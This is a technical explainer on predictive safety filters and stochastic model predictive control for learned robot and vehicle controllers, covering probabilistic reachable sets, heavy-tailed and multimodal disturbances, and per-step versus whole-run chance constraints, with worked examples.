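# Runtime safety layers for learned controllers when prediction errors are heavy-tailed or multimodal

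## What is a runtime safety layer, and what does it have to predict?

A runtime safety layer, also called a safety filter or shield, is software that checks each action from a learned controller before it reaches the machine's motors, and passes, alters or replaces it. The learned controller, or learned policy, is a function that machine learning has fitted from data or from trial and error. It takes in the current state (position, speed, heading) and outputs an action (a steering angle, a throttle setting). Engineers usually can't prove much about its behaviour in states outside its training.

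The safety layer looks for a safe continuation, meaning a sequence of later actions that respects every constraint and ends in a state where the machine can stay indefinitely, such as stationary at the roadside. Checking only the next instant would not be enough, because a car speeding towards a wall half a metre away has not yet broken a constraint but can no longer avoid hitting the wall by steering or braking.

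*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a layer that takes the action the policy proposes at each time step and searches for an N-step plan that ends in a known safe set and starts with an action as close as possible to the proposed one. The machine then takes the plan's first action, which is the proposed action itself if a safe plan can start with it. If the search finds no full-length plan, the layer uses what remains of the last plan it found, called the backup plan. If the search keeps failing, the backup plan takes the machine to the safe set, where a simple controller keeps it. The machine always has a safe action available, provided a plan existed at the start and the predictions are right.

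The guarantee holds wherever the proposed action comes from, even if it is clumsy or random, so the policy need not be trusted. Wabersich and Zeilinger tested this with a crude policy that had to learn, in simulation, to swing a pendulum from hanging (0 degrees) to upright (180 degrees) without passing 185. With the filter, it succeeded after eight episodes, about 30 seconds of motion, and broke no constraints. Without the filter, the same learning policy did break them. A human can also propose the actions, as in the driver-assistance case in *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024). The layer only keeps the car within its constraints and does not make the driver more skilled.

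With a runtime safety layer, engineers rely on the layer's predictions instead of trusting the learned policy directly, and a wrong model can certify unsafe actions. The main theorem in Wabersich and Zeilinger assumes that the gap between model and reality stays inside a known set at all times with some probability, and it guarantees safety with that same probability. If the real gap is larger than assumed, the theorem no longer applies. In their pendulum example, the set comes from a statistical model fitted to data, so the safety of one learned component depends on another. This is still progress, because an engineer can record a model's errors and compare them with the assumed bound, which is easier than measuring whether a policy is safe.

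### The families of safety layer

Layers differ in how they establish that a safe continuation exists. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares the main families. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works backwards from the forbidden states to compute, ahead of time, the largest set of states from which some control can stay safe. The result is close to exact, but the computation runs on a grid that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 50 grid points per variable, a two-variable model needs 2,500 points and a six-variable car model about 15.6 billion. A control barrier function is a formula that is positive inside a safe set, together with a rule that no action may let its value shrink too fast. Checking the rule takes one small calculation per step, but finding a valid formula for a nonlinear machine is hard. Plain distance to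 the road edge, for example, usually fails because it ignores how fast the car is moving towards the edge. Shields come from reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward. Given a finite model, which lists states and the transitions between them, a program can work out the safe actions in advance, and the shield overrides the policy when it picks any other. Predictive safety filters, the kind described above, need only a small safe set to finish in, but they must solve a whole planning problem at every step to find a path into it.

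That planning problem belongs to model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly solves for the best inputs over a finite horizon, applies the first, and plans again. Ordinary MPC minimises something like fuel use or distance from a reference path, while a predictive filter minimises the distance between its first planned input and the proposed one. Both use the same kind of constraints, and the safety argument depends on them, so guarantees proved for stochastic MPC (which treats disturbances as random and allows violations with a small stated probability) transfer to predictive filters. The other families also have probabilistic versions, but these rest on different proofs.

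### Planning a line and allowing for the wobble

Picture a chalk line drawn along a road. The planner draws the line and the car follows it imperfectly. The nominal state $z$ is the noise-free position, a point moving exactly along the chalk. The true state $x$ is where the car actually is, and the error $e = x - z$ is the distance between them. A simple feedback controller adds a correction to the planned input $v$ and steers the car back towards the line:

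$$u(k) = v(k) + K\,e(k).$$

For a linear system, one whose next state is $Ax + Bu + w$ with disturbance $w$, subtracting the nominal motion from the true motion leaves

$$e(k+1) = (A + BK)\,e(k) + w(k).$$

The planned input does not affect how the car deviates from its planned path. An engineer can therefore analyze the deviations once, offline, so the solver in the car only has to compute the noise-free path. Hewing and Zeilinger (2018) base their whole scheme on this split in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems using Probabilistic Reachable Sets*.

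If the disturbance has a hard limit, the planner can allow for the worst case. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) does this by putting a tube around the planned path that the error, once inside, can never leave. A Gaussian (bell-curve) disturbance has no hard limit, so no finite tube is certain to contain the error. The alternative is a chance constraint, which requires the car to stay within its limits with at least a given probability, say 98%. This constraint usually applies to each step separately, which is a weaker guarantee than staying on the road for a whole trip.

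The tube then becomes a probabilistic reachable set: a band around the chalk line, wide enough that a car which started on the line is inside the band at each later step with at least the required probability. In symbols, a set $R$ qualifies at level $p$ if

$$e(0) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(e(k) \in R) \ge p \quad \text{for every } k.$$

Constraint tightening keeps the planned path at least half the band's width from the road edge, so the car is on the road whenever it is inside the band. In a simulation from *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019), a car had to stay within 1 m of the road's centre. Using 98% sets computed from 30 seconds of driving data, the planner had to keep its path within 0.87 m. The same tightening cut the highest acceleration the planner could use from 2 to 0.44 metres per second squared,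 so a safety margin can also restrict quantities other than the one an engineer was worried about.

The last piece is recursive feasibility, the property that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. The standard proof reuses the old line by removing the first step, which the car has already driven, and adding one at the far end, where the line has reached a set in which a known controller can keep it. The result is a valid line for the next step, though perhaps not the best one. This works if the new line begins where the old one predicted, but noise means the car itself will be somewhere else. *Predictive control for nonlinear stochastic systems* (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2024) proves both recursive feasibility and chance constraints for nonlinear systems with unbounded noise, assuming a bound on the noise covariance (its variances and correlations).

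### A car with a metre on each side

Take the simplest possible wobble. A car's lateral error, in metres to the right of its planned line, follows

$$e(k+1) = 0.9\,e(k) + w(k).$$

At each step, the steering removes a tenth of the current offset, and a new disturbance $w$ with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05 m pushes the car sideways. There is 1 m of clearance on each side of the line.

How far does the car typically stray? If the disturbances at different steps are independent, variances add, and multiplying the error by 0.9 multiplies its variance by 0.81:

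$$\mathrm{var}(e(k+1)) = 0.81\,\mathrm{var}(e(k)) + 0.05^2.$$

Starting on the line, the standard deviation is 0.05 m after one step, 0.067 m after two and 0.108 m after ten. It levels off where the variance the steering removes equals the variance the disturbance adds. Calling that long-run variance $V$, we need $V = 0.81V + 0.0025$, so

$$\sqrt{V} = \frac{0.05}{\sqrt{1 - 0.81}} \approx 0.115 \text{ m}.$$

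The clearance is almost nine of these standard deviations, but that may not be enough. The probability of straying a full metre depends on the shape of the distribution, and the calculation assumed only a mean of zero, independence between steps and a finite variance.

The same car shows why people accept probabilistic guarantees instead of planning for the worst case. If we knew only that $w$ never exceeds 0.1 m in either direction, the error could build up to 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 m, which is the entire clearance, so the planner would have no freedom left. Building up that much error would take a run of maximal disturbances in the same direction, which independent disturbances would almost never produce.

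### Errors about the car and errors about everyone else

The errors discussed so far concern the controlled machine itself. They come from disturbances, such as gusts and bumps, and from flaws in the model. Wabersich and colleagues treat the noise statistically but use a worst-case bound for the model mismatch, because mismatch depends on the state and the input and so cannot be treated as independent random draws. In the running example, suppose a tyre model is slightly wrong in left-hand bends and the car drifts 0.05 m to the right at every step of a long one. The offset then settles at 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5 m, more than four times the long-run standard deviation for independent pushes of the same size.

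A safety layer in traffic also has to predict other agents. Steering corrects the car's deviations from its own line, but it can't bring a cyclist back to the position the planner forecast. If the cyclist's sideways position wanders by an independent 0.05 m per step with nothing to correct it, the standard deviation of the forecast error is 0.05√k m after k steps. It reaches 0.27 m after 30 steps and keeps growing without bound. Observing the cyclist again at each step keeps the error small for the first few steps of each new forecast, but the plan has to cover the later steps as well. A bad forecast also gives the planner the wrong allowed region, whereas a disturbance to the car moves it within a fixed one.

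Uncertainty in a prediction is different from uncertainty in what the policy proposes. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, note that a trajectory prediction module may output several plausible paths with likelihoods, but their filter is for policies that propose several manoeuvres at once. They tested it on simulated parking with four possible goals, stationary obstacles and a noise-free model, so there was nothing uncertain to predict. When a wall blocked the favoured side, a filter that followed only the most likely manoeuvre reached a goal in none of 50 runs; in the episode they illustrate, it stopped safely near the wall. Their own filter, which considers all the manoeuvres together, reached a goal in 99 of 100 runs across the blocked and open layouts, without a collision. Handling a multimodal proposal badly prevented progress but left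 the safety constraints working, whereas with a multimodal prediction the constraints themselves may be wrong.

### Three ways for an error to be badly behaved

Engineers often assume that prediction errors are Gaussian, but real errors can depart from that in several ways. The running example makes these easy to compare because very different disturbances have the same mean of zero and standard deviation of 0.05 m. If they are also independent from step to step, they all give the same long-run value of 0.115 m.

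A distribution is heavy-tailed if large values are far more likely than under a Gaussian. A standard example is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve but has tails that shrink only as a power of the distance from the centre. If it has a standard deviation of 0.05 m, a single push of more than half a metre, or ten standard deviations, occurs about once in 2,400 steps, which is every four minutes at ten steps a second. A Gaussian with the same standard deviation would produce one in roughly 10²³ steps. Some heavy-tailed distributions have infinite variance, so the 0.115 m calculation cannot be done for them.

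A distribution is multimodal if it has several separate peaks. Suppose a rutted road pushes the car exactly 0.05 m left or right at each step, with equal probability. No push is near the average of zero, but this disturbance is less dangerous than a Gaussian one because the error can never exceed 0.5 m, which keeps the car well away from the edge. Multimodality causes problems in forecasts. For example, an oncoming car might either turn or go straight, and its two possible positions in two seconds are 8 m apart. If both are equally likely, the average forecast is a spot 4 m from each, where the car will not be. A planner that relies on this average will steer around an empty spot, and one that uses a single wide band around the average may treat the whole junction as blocked.

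A disturbance can also be asymmetric, as when a car drives in a gusty wind from the left with its steering trimmed so that the average push is zero. Between gusts the car drifts left by up to 0.07 m per step, and a gust pushes it right by up to 0.14 m. If the probability density falls in a straight line from its peak at the left end to zero at the right end, the standard deviation is again 0.05 m. This distribution has one peak and hard limits, so the accumulated error can never pass about 0.71 m on the left or about 1.41 m on the right. The right limit is beyond the clearance, but a margin based on the standard deviation treats the two sides alike.

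These are different failures, and fixing one may do nothing for the other. A wider band helps against rare large shoves (how much wider it must be depends on the tails), but it doesn't help a planner predict which way an oncoming car will turn. The difference also affects which guarantees apply. Hewing and Zeilinger prove two, and the stronger one, which covers the car as actually driven with constant replanning, assumes that the disturbance has a single peak and is symmetric about the centre. The t distribution meets that condition despite its tails, but the rutted road and the gusty wind do not. Both of those disturbances have hard limits, and the rutted road could never have pushed the car out of its lane.

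## How can stochastic model predictive control certify a learned policy's actions?

Probabilistic model predictive safety certification, which Wabersich and colleagues proposed in 2019, also covers disturbances that Hewing and Zeilinger's stronger guarantee excludes, such as those from the rutted road. Many planners restart the planned line at the car's measured position at every step. This scheme gives up that restart so that its proof holds for disturbances with any shape of distribution.

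### With a perfect model

Suppose for now that the model is exact and nothing disturbs the machine. At step $k$ the policy proposes an input $u_L(k)$, and the layer solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_L(k) - u_0\|$$

subject to

$$x_0 = x(k), \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i), \quad x_i \in X, \quad u_i \in U, \quad x_N \in X_f.$$

Here $X$ and $U$ are the sets of allowed states and inputs. The plan ends in the terminal safe set $X_f$, and a simple control law $\kappa_f$ can keep the machine there. The layer applies $u_0$ to the machine. If the minimum is zero, the layer has certified the policy's input.

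Recursive feasibility follows as before. The machine moves exactly to $x_1$, so the rest of the previous plan remains feasible once $\kappa_f$ supplies the missing last input. The argument doesn't use the objective, so it holds whatever action the policy proposes.

This argument fails under noise because the system may not move exactly to $x_1$. If a gust pushes the car 10 cm to the right of its planned position, following the rest of the plan may take it over the road edge.

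### Certifying the line instead of the car

Wabersich and colleagues get around this by applying the argument to the nominal state, which no gust can move. The layer keeps a nominal state $z(k)$ in memory, starting from $z(0) = x(0)$. At each step it solves

$$\min_{v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}} \|u_L(k) - v_0 - K(x(k) - z(k))\|$$

subject to

$$z_0 = z(k), \quad z_{i+1} = Az_i + Bv_i, \quad z_i \in X \ominus R_x, \quad v_i \in U \ominus KR_u, \quad z_N \in Z_f.$$

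The sets $R_x$ and $R_u$ are probabilistic reachable sets for the error, at the levels $p_x$ and $p_u$ that the engineer wants for states and inputs. The tightened constraint set $X \ominus R_x$ contains the nominal states that remain in $X$ whichever error from $R_x$ is added. The terminal set $Z_f$ lies inside the tightened limits and has its own control law that keeps the nominal state in $Z_f$. The machine receives $u(k) = v_0 + K(x(k)-z(k))$, and the nominal state in memory advances to $Az(k) + Bv_0$. The measurement $x(k)$ appears in the objective but not in the constraints.

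In the running example, let $x$ be the car's sideways position and $u$ the sideways shift that the steering produces in one step, so $x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k)$. With $K = -0.1$, the error follows $e(k+1) = 0.9e(k) + w(k)$. The road extends 1 m to each side of its centre, and the steering can shift the car by at most 0.2 m per step. If $w$ is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.05 m, a band of ±0.30 m contains the error at each step with about 99% probability. The nominal position must then stay within 0.70 m of the centre, and the planned shift can be at most 0.17 m because the feedback may need the other 0.03 m. This simplified car holds its sideways position when it doesn't steer, so every nominal position within 0.70 m of the centre can serve as a terminal state. A real car has a heading and needs several steps to straighten up, which is why the general scheme plans over a horizon.

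Suppose the nominal position is 0.60 m right of centre and a gust has put the car at 0.75 m, so the error is 0.15 m. If the policy proposes moving 0.05 m further right, the solver sets $v_0 = 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.15 = 0.065$. The nominal position moves to 0.665 m, and the car executes the policy's action unchanged. If the policy proposes 0.12 m instead, the same calculation would give $v_0 = 0.135$ and a nominal position of 0.735 m, which is outside the tightened limit. The solver therefore limits $v_0$ to 0.10, and the car moves 0.085 m instead of 0.12 m.

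### Why the policy cannot spoil the guarantee

The theorem in Wabersich and colleagues assumes that $K$ stabilises the model, that $R_x$ and $R_u$ really are reachable sets at their stated levels, and that a terminal set exists. If the planning problem has a solution at the start, then for every sequence of proposed inputs,

$$\Pr(x(k) \in X) \ge p_x \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr(u(k) \in U) \ge p_u \quad \text{for every } k \ge 0.$$

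Both probabilities apply to each step separately.

The proof begins with the error recursion, in which the planned input has cancelled out:

$$e(k+1) = (A+BK)\,e(k) + w(k).$$

The planned input cancels out of the error even though it depends, through the policy's proposal and the measured state, on every earlier gust. A policy that swerved right whenever the wind blew right would move the nominal line to the right and leave the error unchanged. The error at step 500 therefore has the same distribution under any policy, and an engineer can compute the reachable set $R_x$ before the policy exists. Restarting the nominal line at the measured state would interrupt the error recursion, and $R_x$ would no longer apply directly because it describes an error that evolves from step zero without being reset.

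Next comes the shifted plan. If $v_0^*,\dots,v_{N-1}^*$ solved the problem at step $k$ and led to $z_N^*$, then

$$v_1^*,\;\dots,\;v_{N-1}^*,\;\kappa_f(z_N^*)$$

satisfies every constraint at step $k+1$. The old plan fits exactly because the layer calculates the new nominal state instead of measuring it. A gust of any size changes the objective and leaves the constraints alone, so the problem stays solvable for as long as the machine runs. Wabersich and colleagues contrast this with earlier stochastic MPC schemes, in which one large disturbance could leave the solver without a feasible plan and a separate recovery procedure had to take over.

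The nominal state $z$ is certain to lie in $X \ominus R_x$ at every step, so the true state $x = z + e$ lies in $X$ whenever the error $e$ lies in $R_x$. The error lies in $R_x$ with probability at least $p_x$, so the true state lies in $X$ with at least that probability. The argument holds even if the nominal state and the error are correlated, which they may well be, since both depend on past gusts. The same reasoning applies to the inputs.

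None of these steps requires the error distribution to be Gaussian, symmetric or single-peaked. The distribution's shape matters only when computing the reachable set. For the rutted road, the band ±0.5 m contains the error with certainty, so the theorem applies with probability one. The theorem also covers the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no variance. If the sideways pushes follow a Cauchy distribution and half of them are smaller than 3 mm, the long-run error is also Cauchy but ten times as wide, and a 98% band reaches ±0.95 m. The guarantee still holds, but the planner has only 5 cm left on each side of the road's centre. For Gaussian noise, Wabersich and colleagues take the band from a standard table of quantiles. For other distributions with a known variance, they offer the Chebyshev bound, which gives a wider set.

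The theorem requires the disturbances to be independent of each other and of what the car is doing. If bumps disturb the car more at higher speeds, a policy that drives fast can change the distribution of the error. The theorem also allows the commanded input $v_0 + Ke$ to exceed the input limits with a small probability, but real steering has a mechanical stop and cannot apply such an input. From that step on, the error no longer obeys the recursion.

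Oddly, the layer can also certify an action that moves the car further off the road. Suppose the nominal position is again 0.60 m, but an unusually large gust has pushed the car to 1.05 m, already off the road. The policy proposes moving another 0.05 m to the right. The solver computes $v_0 = 0.095$, the nominal position moves to 0.695 m, and the layer certifies the action. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that such excursions are rare when counted from the start. An ordinary planner that keeps its nominal state in the same way would usually steer back, because its cost penalises the measured distance from the target, whereas the layer's cost penalises only the distance from the policy's proposed action. Since the proof never uses the objective, an engineer could add a term that pulls the car back when it is off the road, without losing either guarantee.

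### When the model is wrong as well

So far, noise has been the only source of error. To also allow for model mismatch, Wabersich and colleagues split the disturbance $w$ into noise $w_s$ and a mismatch $w_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the machine's unknown parameters. They assume that, with probability at least $p_\theta$, the mismatch stays inside a known bounded set for all states and inputs.

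Because the error recursion is linear, the error splits into a part $e_m$ driven by the mismatch and a part $e_s$ driven by the noise. The engineer computes a worst-case set $E$ that $e_m$ cannot leave while the mismatch stays within its bound, and a probabilistic reachable set $R_s$ for $e_s$ at level $p_s$. The total band contains every sum of a point in $E$ and a point in $R_s$, and its level is $p_\theta p_s$.

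In the running example, suppose we are 99% sure that the model is never wrong by more than 0.02 m per step. The mismatch error can then build up to 0.02/(1 − 0.9) = 0.20 m. Adding the 99% noise band of ±0.30 m gives ±0.50 m at a level of 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%. A model error of 2 cm widens the band two-thirds as much as noise with a standard deviation of 5 cm, because the worst case assumes that the model error has the same sign at every step.

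The published proof multiplies the probability that $e_m$ lies in $E$ by the probability that $e_s$ lies in $R_s$ "due to independence". This independence is doubtful, since the mismatch depends on where the car is, and so on earlier gusts. But the 98.01% level still holds if the machine's parameters are independent of the noise during operation, because those parameters determine whether the mismatch respects its bound everywhere, and if it does, $e_m$ stays in $E$ whatever the gusts do. Even without any independence, the two failure probabilities add up to at most 2%, so the level would be 98%. The guarantee depends far more on whether each 99% is right. The two failures also differ in how long they last, since a gust affects a few steps, whereas a car whose model violates the bound may have a band that is too narrow on every trip.

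Wabersich and colleagues build the mismatch set with Bayesian linear regression, which updates a prior distribution over the entries of $A$ and $B$ using recorded data. If the prior and the noise are Gaussian, this gives a region of values that contains the true entries with probability $p_\theta$. The mismatch set must cover the largest disagreement between any model in that region and the average model. Because even a small coefficient error produces a mismatch that grows with the state, no bounded set can cover every conceivable state. They compute the bound over a region of states larger than the permitted one and assume that it also holds beyond that region.

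The terminal set can start as a single point and grow with use. Every nominal state in an earlier successful plan has a known safe continuation. Because the model is linear and the constraints are convex, every weighted average of such states has one too, so the layer can add them all to its terminal set. More driving data also shrinks the mismatch set, so the layer leaves the policy more freedom over time.

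### Learning to drive on a narrow road

Wabersich and colleagues tested the scheme on the simulated car mentioned earlier, which had to learn to follow a weaving path without leaving the road. The car's six state variables were its two position coordinates, heading, speed, acceleration and steering angle. The linear model came from the 30 seconds of recorded driving and used Gaussian noise. Every certified action came with a three-second plan (30 steps of 0.1 seconds) that ended with the car in the middle of the road, driving straight at constant speed. Tightening the constraints with the 98% reachable sets reduced the lateral limit from 1 m to 0.87 m and the largest planned steering angle from 0.70 to 0.64 radians.

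The learner used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores of earlier controllers to choose the next one to try. Without the filter, the learner left the road in many of the first 30 episodes, while the filtered learner stayed on the road in all of them. The layer intervened much less often by the end of those episodes than at the beginning. Across 100 repetitions, the filtered learner improved slightly more slowly and finished with a slightly worse average driving cost.

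A filter that forbids part of the road inevitably reduces performance. It can also slow learning, because the car may carry out a different action from the one the policy chose, which changes the system the policy is learning to control. Many learning algorithms adjust the policy in small steps and need the car's response to change smoothly. Wabersich and colleagues point out that the filtered action changes continuously with the state and the proposed action, since the planning problem is convex. A learner can also calculate how the filter will respond to a small change in the proposed action. They also suggest penalizing proposals that the filter has to alter, so that the policy learns to avoid them.

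The experiment shows that the optimisation works on a realistic problem and that a learner can work with it, but it provides weaker evidence for the guarantee. The published comparison of the 100 repetitions covers the driving objective, not violation rates, so readers can't tell how close the true rate came to the permitted 2%. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover the simulated car, which is nonlinear, because the method for constructing the mismatch set assumes a linear system with unknown coefficients. Finally, the experiment uses a Gaussian noise model, so it doesn't test heavy-tailed or multimodal errors, although the theorem allows both.

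### Machines that are not linear

The first step of the proof fails for a nonlinear system because the difference between $f(x,u)$ and $f(z,u)$ depends on $u$, so the policy can affect how fast errors grow. Köhler and Zeilinger replace the exact error recursion with a bound that holds for every policy that uses only past information.

Their tool is a contraction metric, a way of measuring the distance between two states in which any two copies of the machine that receive the same inputs move closer together. The weights in the metric matter because two positions can drift apart for a moment while the speeds converge. With constant weights $M$, the squared distance between the true and nominal states is $V = (x-z)^\top M (x-z)$. Without noise, it shrinks at every step by at least a factor $\rho < 1$. Zero-mean noise with a bounded covariance adds at most a constant $\bar w$ on average:

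$$\mathbb{E}[V(k+1)] \le \rho\,\mathbb{E}[V(k)] + \bar w.$$

Starting from zero, the average can never exceed $\bar w/(1-\rho)$. To turn an average into a probability, Köhler and Zeilinger use Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds $1/(1-p)$ times its mean with probability at most $1-p$. Therefore, at each step,

$$\Pr\!\left(V(k) \le \frac{1}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\bar w}{1-\rho}\right) \ge p.$$

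The rest of the proof is unchanged. The nominal state follows the noise-free model and never resets, the shifted plan stays feasible, and the tightened limits leave room for the reachable set.

For the error in the running example, $\rho = 0.9^2 = 0.81$ and $\bar w = 0.05^2 = 0.0025$. The 98% band is ±0.81 m, compared with ±0.27 m for Gaussian noise. The wider band is valid for every zero-mean disturbance with that variance, provided the pushes are independent. Cutting the allowed violations from 2% to 0.02% makes it ten times as wide. *Concentration of Stochastic System Trajectories with Time-varying Contraction Conditions* (2026) claims bounds with the tightest dependence on the probability level. Any bound that widens much more slowly than the variance-based band has to assume something about the tails in addition to the variance.

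Köhler and Zeilinger tested their method on a simulated chain of three masses joined by springs, with friction and random wind forces. They checked the bound against seven noise distributions with the same covariance. One was Gaussian, one was log-normal, which is lopsided with a long tail, and five were almost always zero but occasionally took a large positive or negative value. Together these cover every problem described earlier except infinite variance, and the bound held for all seven. The size of the errors also depended on the input, differing by a factor of 50 between a chain at rest and one shaken by a large periodic force, so a margin based only on errors from the resting chain would have been far too small.

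They then compared planners over 15 steps, allowing a 5% chance of violating the constraints at each step. A planner that ignored the noise violated them in up to 14.1% of runs, while their planner did so in 0.0%. Compared with the planner that ignored the noise, theirs took 34 milliseconds instead of 27 to compute a plan and raised the average cost by about 2%. A third planner, which checked each plan against randomly sampled noise, needed 100 samples to get below 5%. With that many samples, it took 2.2 seconds to compute a plan, although the controller had to act every quarter of a second.

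In a longer run with continual replanning, each wind force was zero 99.95% of the time and otherwise about 45 standard deviations in size. Planners that prepare for the worst possible force found no feasible plan. Köhler and Zeilinger's planner violated the constraints at a rate of at most 0.17%, again with 5% allowed. Because it used only the covariance, it was more cautious than the 5% limit required and lost some performance.

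This scheme is a planner with its own cost function, and Köhler and Zeilinger don't present it as a safety layer. But their proofs of feasibility and of the chance constraints don't use the cost, so replacing the cost with the distance to a learned policy's action should give a nonlinear version of the safety layer, without their separate guarantee on average cost. This is an inference from the proofs, and their simulations don't test it.

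The assumptions are also stricter in some ways than in the linear scheme. Köhler and Zeilinger take the model as known exactly, so their scheme has no counterpart to the mismatch set and would need further work to handle a learned model. The basic version also requires the machine to contract without feedback. A car's sideways position does not, because two cars side by side with the same steering stay the same distance apart. Köhler and Zeilinger sketch an extension that adds feedback, but the input limits then hold only with a stated probability. Finding a metric may also be impossible. *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (2025), which builds worst-case tubes from contraction metrics, reports that the search has no solution for some nonlinear systems, so its method cannot be applied to them. Work on this approach continues, for example in *Statistical Contraction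 for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic Systems* (2026).

### Safety layers from 2026

Schoellig and colleagues describe chance-constrained and risk-based planning as the way to extend predictive safety filters to random disturbances, so the 2019 approach is still part of the standard account. Two recent filters work differently.

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) replaces the linear model with an ensemble of neural networks trained on the same data. The filter rejects any plan that enters a region where the networks' predictions disagree, because the data there are too sparse to trust. This addresses a weakness of the linear scheme, whose single mismatch set has to cover both well-explored and unexplored states. Inside the trusted region, the filter surrounds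 the planned path with ellipsoids that contain every possible outcome. It restarts the path from the measured state at every step, which is harmless here because a worst-case set covers all outcomes from any starting point.

In exchange, Frauenknecht and colleagues have to assume that the noise is bounded. The networks predict Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, so the method cuts off the tails. If a disturbance is usually small but occasionally enormous, the ellipsoids must be large enough to cover the enormous case. This same requirement left the worst-case planners without a plan in Köhler and Zeilinger's longer run. The proof also assumes that inside the trusted region, the ensemble's average prediction is correct and its noise estimates are not too small. On standard benchmarks for safe learning, a simplified version of the filter was substantially safer than earlier neural-network filters,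 and the learner performed about as well as it did without a filter.

Jun and Joa keep the noise-free problem but minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy's mixture of manoeuvres assigns to the whole trajectory, instead of the distance to one proposed input. The shifted-plan argument permits any objective, but the planning problem they state has no terminal safe set. Without one, a plan may satisfy every constraint up to its last step and still leave the car with no safe continuation. Their simulated car can stop in a single 0.1-second step, so the omission does little harm in a car park. On a motorway, the same filter could certify an action one step before a collision became unavoidable.

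## What does a chance constraint promise over a whole run?

The 98% guarantee that Wabersich and colleagues prove for their layer applies to each step separately. A trip has many steps, so a car could meet the guarantee and still leave the road on most of its trips. The reader also needs to know whether the probability was computed at the start of the run or from the car's current position, and whether it applies to the planner's forecast or to the car as driven. A theorem may establish only that a plan exists, which does not guarantee that the car is safe.

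### From one step to sixty

*Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, a 2022 paper of that title, separates three kinds of constraint. An individual chance constraint covers one limit at one step, a stage-wise constraint covers all the limits at one step, and a mission-wide constraint covers all the limits at all steps. It also warns that authors use "joint chance constraint" for both stage-wise and mission-wide constraints. The unambiguous name for the whole-run version is joint-in-time. In symbols, the per-step guarantee is

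$$\Pr(x(k) \in X \mid x(0)) \ge p \quad \text{for each } k = 1,\dots,N,$$

and the joint-in-time guarantee is

$$\Pr(x(k) \in X \text{ for every } k = 1,\dots,N \mid x(0)) \ge S.$$

If a constraint holds with probability $p = 0.98$ at each of 60 steps (six seconds of driving at ten steps a second) and violations at different steps are independent, the probability of a run with no violations is $0.98^{60}$, or about 30%. Without independence, the union bound still limits the probability of at least one violation to the sum of the violation probabilities at each step. Here that sum is 60 × 0.02 = 1.2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

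The union bound is more useful in the other direction. To limit the risk over the whole run to 2%, it is enough to limit the risk at each step to 0.02/60, or about 0.033%. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, give the general formula:

$$p \ge 1 - \frac{1-S}{N}.$$

For an hour of driving (36,000 steps), the permitted risk per step falls to about one in 1.8 million. Wang and Gros point out that on long missions such a small permitted risk practically turns the chance constraint into a hard one.

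How far the true figure is from these estimates depends on how much violations cluster in the same runs. Suppose 2% of cars have a faulty sensor and are off the road at every step, while the rest never leave it. The risk at each step is then 2%, and 98% of runs have no violations. If instead no run has more than one violation, a 2% risk at each of 50 steps means that every run has exactly one. So when each of 50 steps is 98% safe, the probability that a whole run is safe can be anywhere from 0 to 98%.

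The car in the running example lies between these extremes. Its steering removes only a tenth of the error per step, so an error that is large now will probably still be large at the next step. With Gaussian disturbances, the error has about a 70% chance of staying inside its 98% band of ±0.27 m for all 60 steps, compared with 30% under independence. When it does leave, it usually stays out longer, with three or four steps outside the band in an average bad run. The exact calculation multiplies conditional probabilities:

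$$\Pr(\text{clean run}) = \prod_{k=1}^{N} \Pr(\text{step } k \text{ clean} \mid \text{all earlier steps clean}).$$

A car that has stayed inside the band so far is less likely than average to be near its edge, so most of these factors are above 0.98. For zero-mean Gaussian errors and a band symmetric about zero, Šidák's inequality guarantees that the probability of a run with no violations is at least as high as it would be if the steps were independent. This guarantee doesn't hold for errors in general. For example, the probability is lower than under independence if a violation never occurs more than once in a run.

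Because Gaussian tails are thin, the union bound widens this car's error band only slightly. At a risk of 0.033% per step, the band is ±0.41 m, whereas about ±0.39 m would contain the error for the whole run with 98% probability. If the engineer knows only the variance, lowering the per-step risk from 2% to 0.033% widens the band from ±0.81 m to ±6.3 m, and no plan fits on the road. An engineer can also divide the 2% total risk unevenly, giving more of it to steps near an obstacle, but Wang and Gros note that this makes the optimisation computationally demanding and still leaves it conservative.

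Checking more often makes both estimates worse. If the planner checks the same six seconds at 600 instants instead of 60 and assigns a 2% risk to each, the independence formula puts the chance of a clean run at about five in a million, although the car's motion is the same. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) shows that as the steps shrink, every path appears certain to collide. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) adds that the summed risk grows towards infinity, whatever the true risk, and that such overestimates can leave a robot unable to find an acceptable plan. Checking less often can miss collisions that happen between checks. For that reason, according to *Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs* (2016), neither the sum nor the product is guaranteed to overestimate the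 risk.

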